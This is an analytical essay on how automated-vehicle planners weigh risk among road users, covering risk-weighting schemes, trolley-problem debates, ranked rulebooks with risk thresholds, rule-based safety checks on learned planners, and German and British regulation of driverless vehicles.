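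According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, the philosophers Kirchmair and Paulo replied to the paper in 2023 that the planner takes some principles out of context and that these principles can conflict. In the cyclist example, minimising total risk favours 1.75 metres while equality favours 2 metres, and the choice between them depends on their weights.

Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the planner considers risk only from the vehicle's own perspective. This criticism is fair in that the planner doesn't estimate how well other road users can predict the vehicle. But their claim that it ignores differences in severity is wrong, because its harm formula gives very different results for the car and the cyclist.

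Later work has also moved away from a single number for risk. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2024) proposes separate limits on the probability of a collision and the harm it would do. If one is high for any person, the other must stay below a threshold, so a low product of the two isn't enough to make a probable collision acceptable.

### Weighing claims

In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) propose Ethical Valence Theory, in which every road user has a claim on the vehicle for their safety. The claim is stronger the worse that person's injuries would be. Each road user also has a "valence", an extra weight for features that the public thinks should matter, such as being a vulnerable type of road user. A "moral profile" then sets the rule for resolving conflicts between these claims.

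Their "risk-averse altruist" profile, for example, favours the person with the highest valence unless the passenger would face a severe risk. Their "threshold egoist" favours the passenger unless somebody with a higher valence would face a severe risk. If the cyclist has the higher valence and any risk above 8 in a billion counts as severe, the altruist passes at 2 metres and the egoist at 1.75. Because of the threshold, the two distances differ by only 0.25 metres, much less than the profiles' names suggest.

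The 2020 version applied only when every available action would break a basic duty, such as not endangering anyone. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, extended the weights to normal driving, where a stronger claim makes the vehicle slow down or leave more space. If the designers multiply the cyclist's risk by such a weight and minimise the total, the best gap in the example is:

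| Weight on the cyclist's risk (passenger = 1) | Best gap |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 1.5 m |
| 0.2 to 1.5 | 1.75 m |
| 1.5 to 4 | 2 m |
| Above 4 | 2.25 m |

Adjusting one number can therefore reproduce the choices of an egoist, an altruist and most people in between. The theory is flexible, but it doesn't determine which choice is right. Evans and colleagues accept this and propose using their method to test whether the public finds a vehicle's decisions acceptable. They argue that machines don't deliberate about ethics, so responsibility for the profile stays with the people who design and deploy the vehicle.

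Their framework also explicitly allows for partiality. A passenger may expect her own car to favour her, and the framework can count that expectation as one consideration among several. Geisslinger's planner has no term for it. Partiality is harder to defend to a cyclist, who has no say in the passenger's choice of car.

Choosing whom to hit based on a feature that accurately predicts injury can still backfire. Evans and colleagues discuss Goodall's example of a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Hitting the rider with the helmet does less harm, but if riders knew cars did this, they would have a reason not to wear one. Hitting the rider without a helmet looks like a punishment for breaking the law. Leaving helmets out of the calculation avoids both problems, although the car will then sometimes cause a worse injury than it had to.

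### What crash dilemmas can contribute

Much of the public debate has instead concerned trolley cases, in which an agent must choose between two actions with known results, and either choice goes against somebody's interests. In Philippa Foot's original, the driver of a runaway tram must choose between killing five workmen and steering on to a track where he would kill one. In the version for cars, the choice is usually between harming pedestrians and harming a passenger, as in the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked the public whom a car should spare.

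Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, answers four objections to using trolley problems. One is that these cases won't happen. Keeling replies that they don't need to, because their purpose is to isolate what matters morally. Similarly, physicists learn about real gases from a law that describes ideal gases, which don't exist.

His best example is a motorcyclist skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An automated car can brake and let the pedestrians die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving them. If minimising harm were all that mattered, the car would have to accelerate. Most people would probably accept that the car is allowed to brake, which suggests that the difference between killing and letting die matters too.

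This argument answers anyone who thinks imaginary cases can teach us nothing. The comparison with gases is weaker, because physicists can measure how far a real gas departs from the law, and there is no such check on a moral principle. The distinction between killing and letting die also gives little help with the cyclist, because every gap the car could leave exposes somebody to a danger the car itself creates.

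The next objection is that real driving involves risk, while the outcomes in trolley cases are certain. Keeling answers that a planner can't calculate an expected value until somebody has settled what is valuable, and trolley cases help with that. He is right about severity scores. But in almost every pass of the cyclist, nobody gets hurt, whichever gap the car leaves. The gap does change how much danger each person faces, and we can't learn from a case whose outcomes are certain whether an unequal share of danger is itself unfair. Keeling defines outcomes broadly enough to include how danger is shared, but he would need other examples to find out how much that matters.

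In *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles*, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2021) ran four experiments in which participants programmed a car to save either five pedestrians or its driver. Most chose the pedestrians, but the perceived risk of injury affected their choices. Surveys that describe only deaths that are certain may therefore be a poor guide to choices about smaller risks.

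Another objection is that trolley cases seem to yield explicit rules, whereas many vehicles rely on trained networks. Keeling concedes that trolley cases can't be turned directly into crash software, partly because such software would need more information than a car's sensors can provide. He defends a more modest use, in which the cases help designers decide what makes an action right before they look for a way to implement it.

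Keeling may concede too much about explicit rules, since planners such as Geisslinger's use written formulas and even learned planners can have written checks. One principle he discusses, from the philosopher Frances Kamm, forbids killing one person merely as a means of saving others. But he doesn't explain how an engineer could train a network to recognise when a death is a means, and the principle itself includes no method for doing so.

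In *The folly of trolleys*, written for the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, Roff (2018) explains that a vehicle trained by reward makes a long series of decisions with incomplete information. To teach it to handle trolley cases, engineers would have to train it on hundreds or thousands of them and specify the right answers in advance, but philosophers dispute what those answers are. Roff thinks the important moral choices lie in the goals and trade-offs that engineers give the system (its value function) and in wider effects, such as whether poorer districts benefit from automated deliveries.

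Roff's point about the value function is convincing, but it doesn't make trolley cases useless, because somebody still has to decide what belongs in that function. Keeling's motorcyclist case is a reason to include more than harm. Roff's argument about scale is stronger. Trolley cases present a single choice, but some problems appear only when vehicles follow the same policy over a billion passes.

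### A moral answer to a political problem

The remaining objection is that trolley cases address the wrong question. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, whom Keeling quotes, argues that they are about an individual's choice, when society has to make a collective one. Because people disagree about moral principles and a solution needs broad acceptance, society needs some kind of compromise.

Keeling's first reply is that people already accept laws based on moral arguments, such as those against theft and murder. This is true but has limited force, because almost everyone agrees that murder is wrong. The cyclist's gap is more like a speed limit or a tax rate, where people can agree on every relevant principle and still disagree about the number. No trolley case shows whether the weight on the cyclist's risk should be 1.4 or 1.6, yet in the example that difference moves the car by 25 centimetres.

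Keeling's second reply is better. He grants that the problem has "a social choice element", meaning that it partly involves turning individual preferences into a collective decision, but denies that it is only a social choice problem. Public acceptance may be necessary, but it isn't sufficient. If the vehicle's values depended on preferences alone, a majority could make them immoral, for example by voting to give some group's safety no weight.

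This defeats the claim that moral argument is irrelevant, but it doesn't answer the version of the political charge that concerns authority. Even if a developer's philosophers have found the correct weight, the cyclist can still ask what entitles a private company to impose it on her, and the weight being correct is not a full answer. Politics also involves more than counting preferences, since legislators have to hear objections, give public reasons and revise rules that turn out badly. Moral arguments, including those from trolley cases, can rule out some weights and support others, but somebody with authority over all the affected road users has to choose among the weights that remain.

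Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the risk ceiling to be set by consensus among all road users. Yet they also call user choice "an important requirement" and accept that individuals may want different ethical emphases. These two aims conflict when one person's setting changes another's risk. If the passenger can lower the weight from 1.6 to 1.4, for example, she cuts her own risk from 5 in a billion to 2 and raises the cyclist's from 5 to 7.

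## Combining ranked rules with predicted outcomes

A rulebook is a set of rules, each with a way to measure how far it is violated, placed in an order of priority that may leave some rules unranked. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) set out the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company owned by the supplier Aptiv. A rulebook needs only a judgement about which rules matter more. People who can't agree whether a cyclist's risk should count 1.4 or 1.6 times as much as a passenger's may still agree that avoiding a collision matters more than staying in lane.

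### How a rulebook compares trajectories

A rule in a rulebook gives each trajectory a score, rather than just passing or failing it as a simple fixed condition would. The score is zero if the trajectory complies and grows with the size of the violation. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues suggest measuring how long the car was above the limit, perhaps multiplied by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. A car that can't comply with a rule can then choose the trajectory that violates it least, even if every outcome is catastrophic.

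One rule can outrank another, rank equally with it or be incomparable with it. In *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), for example, avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly, staying on the drivable surface ranks equally with respecting the direction of the lane, and protecting property is incomparable with protecting animals.

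A trajectory x is at least as good as a trajectory y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly. In symbols, where r(x) is the amount by which x violates rule r, and r′ > r means that r′ has priority over r:

x ≲ y if, for every r with r(x) > r(y), there is an r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y)

If x passes this test against y and y fails it against x, x is strictly better.

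One of Censi and colleagues' examples fits the stationary van. The car has four options, and most of the scores are simply 1 for a violation and 0 for none:

| | Blocked | Crosses lane boundary | Too close to the van | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | 1 | 0 | 1 | Shortest |
| Squeeze past in lane | 0 | 0 | 1 | Second shortest |
| Cross the line | 0 | 1 | 0 | Third shortest |
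| Cross and swing wide | 0 | 1 | 0 | Longest |

Suppose that getting past the van ranks highest and path length lowest, with lane keeping and clearance in between, neither ranked above the other. All three ways of passing then beat stopping, and crossing the line beats swinging wide. But squeezing past and crossing the line are incomparable, because each breaks a rule that the other keeps and no higher rule separates them. The car squeezes past if somebody ranks lane keeping above clearance, and crosses the line if they rank clearance higher. Censi and colleagues obtained both results when they planned the manoeuvre for nuTonomy's research car, a Renault Zoe.

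### Strict rankings and weighted sums

A rulebook that puts all its rules in a single order is a strict ranking. It works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. If the collision rule comes first, the planner compares lane violations only among trajectories that do equally well on collisions.

At the other extreme, all the rules rank equally. The test then gives no verdict whenever two rules favour different trajectories. Developers can settle the matter by merging equal rules into one:

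merged rule = a × first rule + b × second rule

Merging two rules produces a weighted sum, and any positive weights a and b preserve the preferences that the rulebook already contained. An ordinary cost function is therefore a rulebook whose rules have all been merged. Censi and colleagues merged two rules for a lane change near a junction, one against changing lane late and one against turning sharply. The path depended on the weight they gave to the rule against sharp turns.

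Practical rulebooks fall between these extremes. The one in nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules for a limited area. Censi and colleagues estimated that a rulebook fully covering the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200 rules, including one against scaring farm animals, in about a dozen ranked groups.

The order of the rules can change the outcome of a crash. In one experiment, the planner was travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles seemed to appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, both moving slowly towards it. With its braking limited to 3.5 m/s², it couldn't stop in time. When all collisions counted alike, it swerved into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to brake. When avoiding collisions that would be its own fault took priority, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.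 A planner that strictly ranks fault above severity will accept a harder impact to avoid blame, however much harder it is. Developers have a financial reason to prefer that ranking, which the people in the other vehicles don't share.

Strict rankings also have trouble with uncertain outcomes. The risk of a collision is almost never exactly zero, so if collision risk strictly outranks progress, the smallest reduction in risk justifies any delay. A car that followed this ranking consistently would stay parked. Wongpiromsarn, who also worked on the 2019 paper, deals with this by giving each rule a risk measure and a threshold:

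excess risk = risk − threshold, or zero if the risk is below the threshold

The planner then ranks trajectories by excess risk. Everything below the threshold counts as equally good, which lets lower-ranked rules decide.

### A car approaching pedestrians

Wongpiromsarn's example has a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) on a two-lane road, with a group of pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Nobody is in the road. The car can hold its speed, slow gently at 1 m/s², brake at 4.5 m/s² until it stops, or hold its speed and shift 1 metre sideways. What the pedestrians do depends partly on the car, because some of them take slowing as a sign that it is giving way:

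| Pedestrians | Probability | When somebody enters the road |
|---|---|---|
| Stay on the pavement | 98% | Never |
| Erratic, such as a child who doesn't look | 0.1% | Whatever the car does |
| Take any slowing as yielding | 0.9% | If the car slows gently or stops hard |
| Take only hard braking as yielding | 1% | If the car stops hard |

Each of the four rules has its own score. The collision score is the square of the impact speed, and the lane-keeping score is the sideways deviation in metres. The traffic-flow score is how far the car's speed is below the limit, and the comfort score is the square of any braking beyond 1 m/s². The rules come from an earlier study of public preferences, which found that people disagree about the best way to drive.

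| | Chance somebody enters | Collision score if they do | Lane | Flow | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0.1% | 225 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slow gently | 1% | 175 | 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| Stop hard | 2% | 0 | 0 | 15 | 12.25 |
| Shift 1 m | 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Slowing gently has a higher expected collision score than holding speed, although it looks more cautious. Its score is 1% of 175, or 1.75, compared with 0.1% of 225, or 0.225, for holding speed. Gentle braking over 25 metres only reduces the speed from 15 to 13.2 m/s, so an impact is slightly less severe, but somebody is ten times as likely to step out.

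This result depends on an illustrative assumption that 90 in 10,000 pedestrian groups would take gentle slowing as yielding. If fewer than about 3 in 10,000 did, slowing would have the lower expected score. But the example still shows why a planner can't predict pedestrians' movements first and then choose its own as though they wouldn't react.

The two zeros in the collision column also depend on favourable assumptions. At 4.5 m/s², a car travelling at 15 m/s needs exactly 25 metres to stop, with no allowance for a delay or a wet road. Shifting sideways avoids the pedestrians, but the example leaves out oncoming traffic. Wongpiromsarn notes that in the real incident behind the example, in Romania, a Tesla swerved to avoid a person who had fallen into the road, then collided with an oncoming car.

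### One ranking and four best actions

Throughout the example, avoiding collisions ranks above lane keeping, which ranks above traffic flow and comfort. Flow and comfort are not ranked against each other. Each of the four actions can still be the best, depending on the risk measures and thresholds.

A risk measure reduces a range of possible scores to one number. The expected score is the average, and the worst case is the highest score that could occur. Value at risk at 99.9% is the lowest score that the outcome has at least a 99.9% chance of not exceeding. Conditional value at risk at 99.9% is the average over the worst 0.1% of outcomes. Stopping hard and shifting sideways have a collision risk of zero on all four measures, but the other two actions change places:

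| Measure of collision risk | Hold speed | Slow gently |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0.225 | 1.75 |
| Worst case | 225 | 175 |
| Value at risk, 99.9% | 0 | 175 |
| Conditional value at risk, 99.9% | 225 | 175 |

Holding speed has a value at risk of zero because nobody steps out in exactly 99.9% of cases. At any higher percentage, its value at risk jumps to 225. With the thresholds for flow and comfort at zero, these settings produce the four results:

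| Measure of collision risk | Collision threshold | Lane threshold | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at risk, 99.9% | 0 | 0.5 m | Hold speed |
| Worst case | 0 | 0.5 m | Stop hard |
| Worst case | 0 | 1 m | Shift 1 m |
| Worst case | 200 | 0.5 m | Slow gently |

In the first row, the planner accepts a 0.1% chance of a collision, and holding speed breaks no other rule. In the next two rows, only stopping and shifting satisfy the collision rule, so the choice between them depends on whether a deviation of 1 metre is acceptable. In the last row, holding speed fails the collision rule and shifting fails the lane rule. Slowing gently is then better than stopping hard for flow and comfort. Wongpiromsarn doesn't mention that this result needs a lane threshold below 1 metre. With a threshold of 1 metre or more, shifting satisfies every rule and the planner chooses it.

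Slowing gently can never be best on the expected score, since any threshold that accepts 1.75 also accepts 0.225. It is best only if the planner scores a collision by its severity and ignores its likelihood. Even then, a threshold of 200 makes hitting a pedestrian at 14 m/s (50 km/h) acceptable and hitting one at 15 m/s unacceptable, which would be hard to defend in public.

Wongpiromsarn proves that the comparisons never run in a circle, so the planner can't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Wongpiromsarn also proves that if an alternative does better than the chosen trajectory on one rule, the chosen trajectory has an advantage in some possible scenario on another rule that is not lower in priority. A developer can therefore always give a reason for the car's choice. But in the example such a reason exists for all four actions, so being able to explain a decision doesn't show that it was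 a good one.

### What the ranking leaves to the developer

Wongpiromsarn suggests that a regulator could write a rulebook for judging events afterwards, when pedestrians' actions are known. A system designer would then add a risk measure and a threshold to each rule so that the car can plan under uncertainty. Censi and colleagues proposed a similar division, in which national or global regulation would set the priorities for safety and liability after public discussion, and manufacturers would set the rest. They argued that "it should not be up to engineers" to choose the safety and liability priorities.

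In the example, the regulator's ranking stays the same, but the designer's settings determine whether the car stops for the pedestrians or drives past at full speed. The designer's engineering choices therefore involve values too, because choosing a collision threshold means deciding how much danger pedestrians must accept so that traffic can keep moving.

Judging events afterwards doesn't give the regulator much of that control back. A car that holds its speed breaks no rule and gets a perfect score if nobody steps out, which is what happens 999 times in 1,000. A car that stops hard loses points for flow and comfort every time. The regulator sees the danger of holding speed only when somebody gets hurt. At the example's probabilities, a fleet that made 10,000 such passes a day would hit about ten people daily.

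The regulator could set the collision measure and threshold as well. The developer would still estimate the probabilities, and an optimistic estimate could bring a dangerous action under the threshold. But the regulator can check the estimates against the fleet's records. If pedestrians step out once in 1,000 passes, a large fleet will soon record enough cases to show whether the developer's figure is roughly right.

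*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026), a follow-up, describes an algorithm that searches a continuous range of policies, discards regions that can't contain the best one, and reports how far its answer could be from the best. The algorithm first puts all the rules in a single order that keeps the regulator's rankings. Any policy that is best under this order is also among the best under the original rulebook, so the developer doesn't contradict the regulator. But where the regulator left two rules unranked against each other, the developer also chooses which takes priority.

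The algorithm also assumes a known limit on how fast risk changes as the policy changes. The pedestrian example violates this assumption because the chance that somebody steps out doubles as soon as braking exceeds 3 m/s². A model in which pedestrians' reactions change gradually with braking might satisfy it.

### Changing priorities with the situation

One ranking may not suit every journey. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which making progress may outrank staying on the correct side of the road. It sorts rules into groups, such as safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort, and reorders whole groups to suit the context, so developers don't have to rank hundreds of pairs of rules again. But somebody has to define the contexts, and the car has to recognise them. Reed and colleagues found the same difficulty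 in any special code for emergencies.

In ordinary driving, the ranking often makes no difference. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) compared two ways of planning with a five-rule rulebook in 150 everyday scenarios, and both satisfied all five rules in most of them. The recorded driver had kept the three highest-ranked rules in every scenario, so it was always possible to satisfy those three together. The ranking matters when a car can't satisfy every rule, and tests on typical traffic include few such cases.

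Thresholds have their own drawback, which is that once holding speed falls within the limit on collision risk, the planner gives it the same collision score as an action with no risk. Developers can reduce this problem by adding a second collision rule, without a threshold, at the bottom of the order. If holding speed and shifting sideways both satisfied all the other rules, the extra rule would make the car shift. It still would not make the car stop, because stopping breaks the higher-ranked flow and comfort rules.

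### Safety checks over learned planners

Another way to combine the two designs is to have a rule-based check accept or reject what a learned planner proposes. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces this approach to the Simplex architecture, in which a verified basic controller takes over from a high-performance one when safety is at risk.

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a recent version of this approach. A learned driving model outputs a command, and a safety guard activates the traffic-safety rules relevant to the scene. The car carries out the command if it is safe under those rules; otherwise, the guard substitutes the closest safe command. The guard needs no training and can be attached to any end-to-end model that makes its scene information available.

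A safety check of this sort amounts to a rulebook with two ranks, in which passing the check comes first and the learned planner's preference second. The planner's preference therefore settles every value judgement among the options that pass. If the check requires a gap of at least 1.5 metres to a cyclist, for example, the planner's training would determine how the cyclist and the passenger share the danger. In the pedestrian example, a limit of 0.1% on the chance of a collision would rule out only the option of slowing gently. A planner trained on human driving would then probably hold its speed, which Wongpiromsarn describes as typical of human drivers.

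The check can also fail if its information is wrong. Axios quotes Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai as warning that even the best AI models "still hallucinate", which is a good reason to have a check. But the validation layer that Waymo calls independent and "a hard backstop" also uses AI. In Waymo's 2025 description, the component that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them, so a mistake about what is on the road could affect both the trajectories and their validation. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025) raises the same concern about validators that interpret rules written in ordinary language. It adds that guarantees based on past data are hard to extend to situations unlike any in the data.

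When no proposal passes, most systems brake. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a system that plans recovery manoeuvres, braking is the last resort and the only trajectory exempt from the check. This is reasonable because the car has to do something. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) gives an example of a filter that blends the learned command with braking when the car's stopping margin gets too small. Engineers can make the filter stricter without losing its guarantee, since braking harder or sooner never lengthens the stopping distance. But some pedestrians take braking as an invitation to step in front of the car, so the guarantee holds only if its assumptions cover such reactions.

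Checks make a system easier to investigate. Le Large and colleagues built a shared verifier that attributes each rejection to a specific planner and reason, then tries the next-best proposal. However, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* concludes that most published work on end-to-end driving demonstrates safety through better benchmark results, not formal guarantees.

### Ethical goal functions

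Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, propose using neural networks for perception and for predicting how other road users will move. A layer of explicit models would then plan, guided by a written ethical goal function. Developers would be responsible for how well the vehicle interprets and predicts the world, and regulators would oversee the values in the function. The proposal builds on the goal function of Reed and colleagues, and Martens co-wrote both papers.

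The function follows what Gros and colleagues call augmented utilitarianism, which considers who is acting, the kind of action, its results and how people experience it. An initial list of attributes includes physical damage, psychological damage, moral responsibility, legality and damage to the vehicle.

A diverse sample of the public would rank these attributes in high-risk and low-risk scenarios, explain their choices and suggest anything missing. Regulators would check the results against the law, and the process would repeat as values changed. Gros and colleagues accept that participants won't agree completely, that explicit models are expensive to write and maintain, and that reasoning with many rules can become too slow. They report no driving tests and give no weights.

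According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla replaced its old code with an end-to-end system after finding that "codifying human values was really difficult". A defender of written functions can answer that the values are still present in a trained system, where they are harder to find. Wongpiromsarn expects rulebooks to be most useful for choosing among a few candidates from several planners, some of them learned. Developers would then only need to write enough rules to tell those candidates apart.

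The public exercise suits a rulebook better than it suits a goal function. If participants rank physical damage above legality, a rulebook can use that order directly. A goal function also requires a measure of how much illegality is acceptable to avoid a given amount of damage, which a ranking doesn't provide. But the ranking also doesn't show what chance of physical damage participants would accept on an ordinary street, and a vehicle following a rulebook needs that number to plan.

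## Standards set by legislators and regulators

Legislators and regulators have a good claim to decide how much risk a planner may accept, but so far most of them have written general duties and left developers to set the limit.

### The case for public authority

A cyclist has no say in how an automated car passes her and can't see its settings. A passenger who dislikes how a company's cars drive can use another company, but the cyclist will meet those cars anyway. A public authority answers to both, whereas only the passenger is the developer's customer. If passengers prefer cars that favour them, a developer that gives cyclists more room at its passengers' expense may lose business to competitors that don't.

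Road users also have to predict what others will do. If every company chose its own way of taking turns at a junction, drivers and pedestrians would have to learn each one. For some choices, such as which side of the road to drive on, sharing a single standard matters more than which one it is. But a mistake in a common standard affects every vehicle at once, and a loose standard may not make vehicles compatible, as Li and colleagues' example showed.

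### Rules and standards in law

The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow, in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), distinguished laws by when their content is decided. A ban on driving above 55 mph is a rule, because the legislature decides in advance what is forbidden, while a ban on "excessive" speed is a standard, because a court decides afterwards what that means. Rules take more work to write, because somebody has to study the roads first. Standards take more work to apply, because drivers have to guess what they require and courts have to settle each case. Kaplow concluded that rules are worth the extra work when the same situation comes up often, and that standards suit situations that are rare and varied. On that reasoning, a rule suits following distance, which comes up constantly, and a standard suits rare events such as a burning vehicle.

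In an automated vehicle, the developer rather than the driver decides what a legal standard means in practice. A human driver can judge what is "excessive" while driving, without defining it beforehand. A planner needs something more definite before it moves, either a written figure or a tendency acquired in training. The standard in the statute therefore becomes something close to a rule in the software. A court can still disagree with that rule later, but a fleet may already have applied it millions of times.

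### Germany

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules in 2017. It gave protecting people priority over protecting animals or property when an accident is unavoidable. The commission thought that a choice between one human life and another depended too much on the circumstances to standardise. It prohibited distinctions by age, gender or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibited offsetting one victim against another, but accepted that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It held that people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice those who don't.

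In 2021 the German parliament wrote part of this into section 1e of the Road Traffic Act, which lists what the equipment of a driverless vehicle must be able to do:

| Situation | What section 1e fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | The vehicle obeys traffic rules by itself | Gaps and speeds that the traffic rules leave open |
| A threatened accident | It has a system designed to avoid and reduce harm | How to estimate harm |
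| Unavoidable harm to one interest or another | It considers how important each interest is, with human life highest | How to compare the interests below human life |
| Unavoidable danger to one person or another | It gives no weight to personal characteristics | Whether numbers count, and how to share the danger |
| No way on without breaking a traffic rule | It stops in a minimal risk condition and proposes a manoeuvre to a human | Which manoeuvres to propose |

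The ban on using personal characteristics is a rule, and a regulator could check it by looking at what information the planner receives. Priority for human life is also fixed in advance, but only for harm that the vehicle can't avoid. Without that limit, a strict ranking would keep the car parked.

Section 1e gives little guidance on a car passing a cyclist, since no harm is unavoidable there and none of the four gaps in the earlier example depends on anyone's personal characteristics. The German traffic code is more specific. It requires drivers to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist in a built-up area and at least 2 metres elsewhere, a rule legislators could set without knowing anything about planners. All four gaps are lawful in town, but on a country road the rule excludes the gaps of 1.5 and 1.75 metres, one of which has the fewest total injuries.

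The technical supervisor in the last row of the table is a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve the manoeuvres it proposes. If a parked delivery van blocks the lane beside a solid line, for example, the automated vehicle may not decide on its own to cross the line. It stops, suggests crossing and sends the supervisor data about the scene. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre if it doesn't endanger traffic. *Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on European approval rules and minimal risk conditions, describes a related rule that a vehicle must provide views of its interior and surroundings if the developer's safety concept relies on a remote operator. Remote staff can still make mistakes, as Waymo's agent in Austin did by giving a false answer.

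This arrangement works when a delay of a minute or two is acceptable. It doesn't work when a box falls off a lorry, because a car at 72 km/h covers 20 metres every second and nobody could answer in time. It also doesn't suit a vehicle that has stopped just past a blind bend, where waiting is dangerous. In both cases the duty to obey traffic rules conflicts with the duty to reduce harm, and section 1e doesn't rank them. A German lawyer could appeal to necessity, a general defence for someone who breaks a regulation to avert a greater danger. But the developer would still have to guess what a court will accept, as under recommendation 4.

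### The British test

In Great Britain, a vehicle must pass a "self-driving test" to be authorised under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which opened a consultation on how to apply the test, the vehicle must be designed or adapted to travel autonomously and be capable of doing so "safely and legally". The Act defines "safely" as travelling to an acceptably safe standard and "legally" as travelling with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. Both definitions are standards in Kaplow's sense. Under the second, a vehicle can pass the test even if it will occasionally break a traffic rule.

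A statement of safety principles will guide the Secretary of State for Transport, who decides whether a vehicle passes. The Act requires ministers to frame the principles with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that roads in Great Britain will be safer than they would be without these vehicles.

The careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired, distracted or drunk. The law commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland had earlier offered three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and a level of safety above the human average. Their respondents agreed only that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general. When a previous government proposed the competent and careful driver as the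 standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it.

Ministers have now proposed the same level, arguing that nobody has defined a higher one, that the UN rules use this one, and that requiring more would delay vehicles that could prevent injuries. Other respondents thought it unambitious for machines that don't get tired. That objection has some force, since the Act allows ministers to set a higher level and the draft treats this one only as a minimum.

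### Ten principles in no stated order

The draft contains ten principles. Principle 1 requires vehicles to follow traffic laws and the Highway Code. Principle 3 requires them to predict hazards and take safe, timely action to avoid or minimise harm. Principle 6 requires them to improve safety for everyone, which includes seeking to minimise risk to occupants and other road users.

The draft doesn't rank these principles. For the vehicle that has stopped beside a solid line just past a blind bend, principle 1 is a reason to wait, and principles 3 and 6 are reasons to cross if the oncoming lane is clear. Principle 5, which requires predictable behaviour, doesn't settle whether to wait or cross, because a stationary car round a bend may surprise people as much as one crossing the line.

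One argument for leaving the principles unranked is that the minister, who must have "particular regard" to them, judges a whole vehicle and can weigh a rare, sensible breach against thousands of lawful miles. Another is that a strict ranking with compliance on top would make the vehicle wait in every case, however dangerous waiting became. But the planner has to choose at the bend, long after the minister has decided, and without guidance on how to rank the principles, the developer sets the order.

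The draft itself contains no numbers, but Principle 1 brings in the Highway Code, which contains advice as well as law. The advice includes leaving a two-second gap on faster roads and at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist at up to 30 mph. A human driver who ignores this advice doesn't automatically commit an offence, but an automated vehicle judged against the whole Code would have numerical rules for some of the most common situations on the road.

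Under Principle 6, vehicles should also avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Suppose that human drivers now leave the cyclist 1.75 metres, which in the earlier example meant 2 injured passengers and 7 injured cyclists per billion passes. An automated car that left 1.5 metres would injure 1 passenger and 12 cyclists, which few people would call proportionate. A car that left 2 metres would injure 5 of each. The passengers' risk would more than double, but only to the same level as the cyclists'. Whether that increase is disproportionate depends on whether it is compared with the passengers' old risk, the cyclists' risk or the benefit to the cyclists, which the draft doesn't specify.

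### Why ministers chose behaviours over a number

A respondent to an earlier call for evidence and a participant in the government's public workshops suggested a numerical target. For example, vehicles might need to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or match the safest few per cent of drivers. The Department for Transport decided against a target for several reasons. British trials are too small to produce statistically significant results in the next few years. Safety varies between types of road, and some police forces' collision records have been unreliable. Collision statistics also arrive too late for a minister to use them when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle.

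A small trial would take many years to show that automated vehicles have a lower fatality rate than human drivers. The designers of RSS used a human rate of one death per 30 million miles. A fleet would have to drive about 90 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was lower. A hundred cars driving 50,000 miles a year each would take 18 years. The human rate on British roads is lower, so a trial there would take longer.

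The argument is weaker once large fleets are running. Serious injuries are much more common than deaths, and the Department itself cites Waymo's research, which found 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. The Act also requires the minister to report every year on whether the vehicles meet its two aims, which seems hard to do without numbers. The European Union's approval rules do give an indicative figure of one death per ten million hours of operation.

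The draft instead bases its principles on behaviours people associate with careful driving, such as anticipating hazards and interacting well with other road users. Authorities can test for these behaviours before a vehicle carries anyone. The British driving-test and vehicle-approval agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter examiner training.

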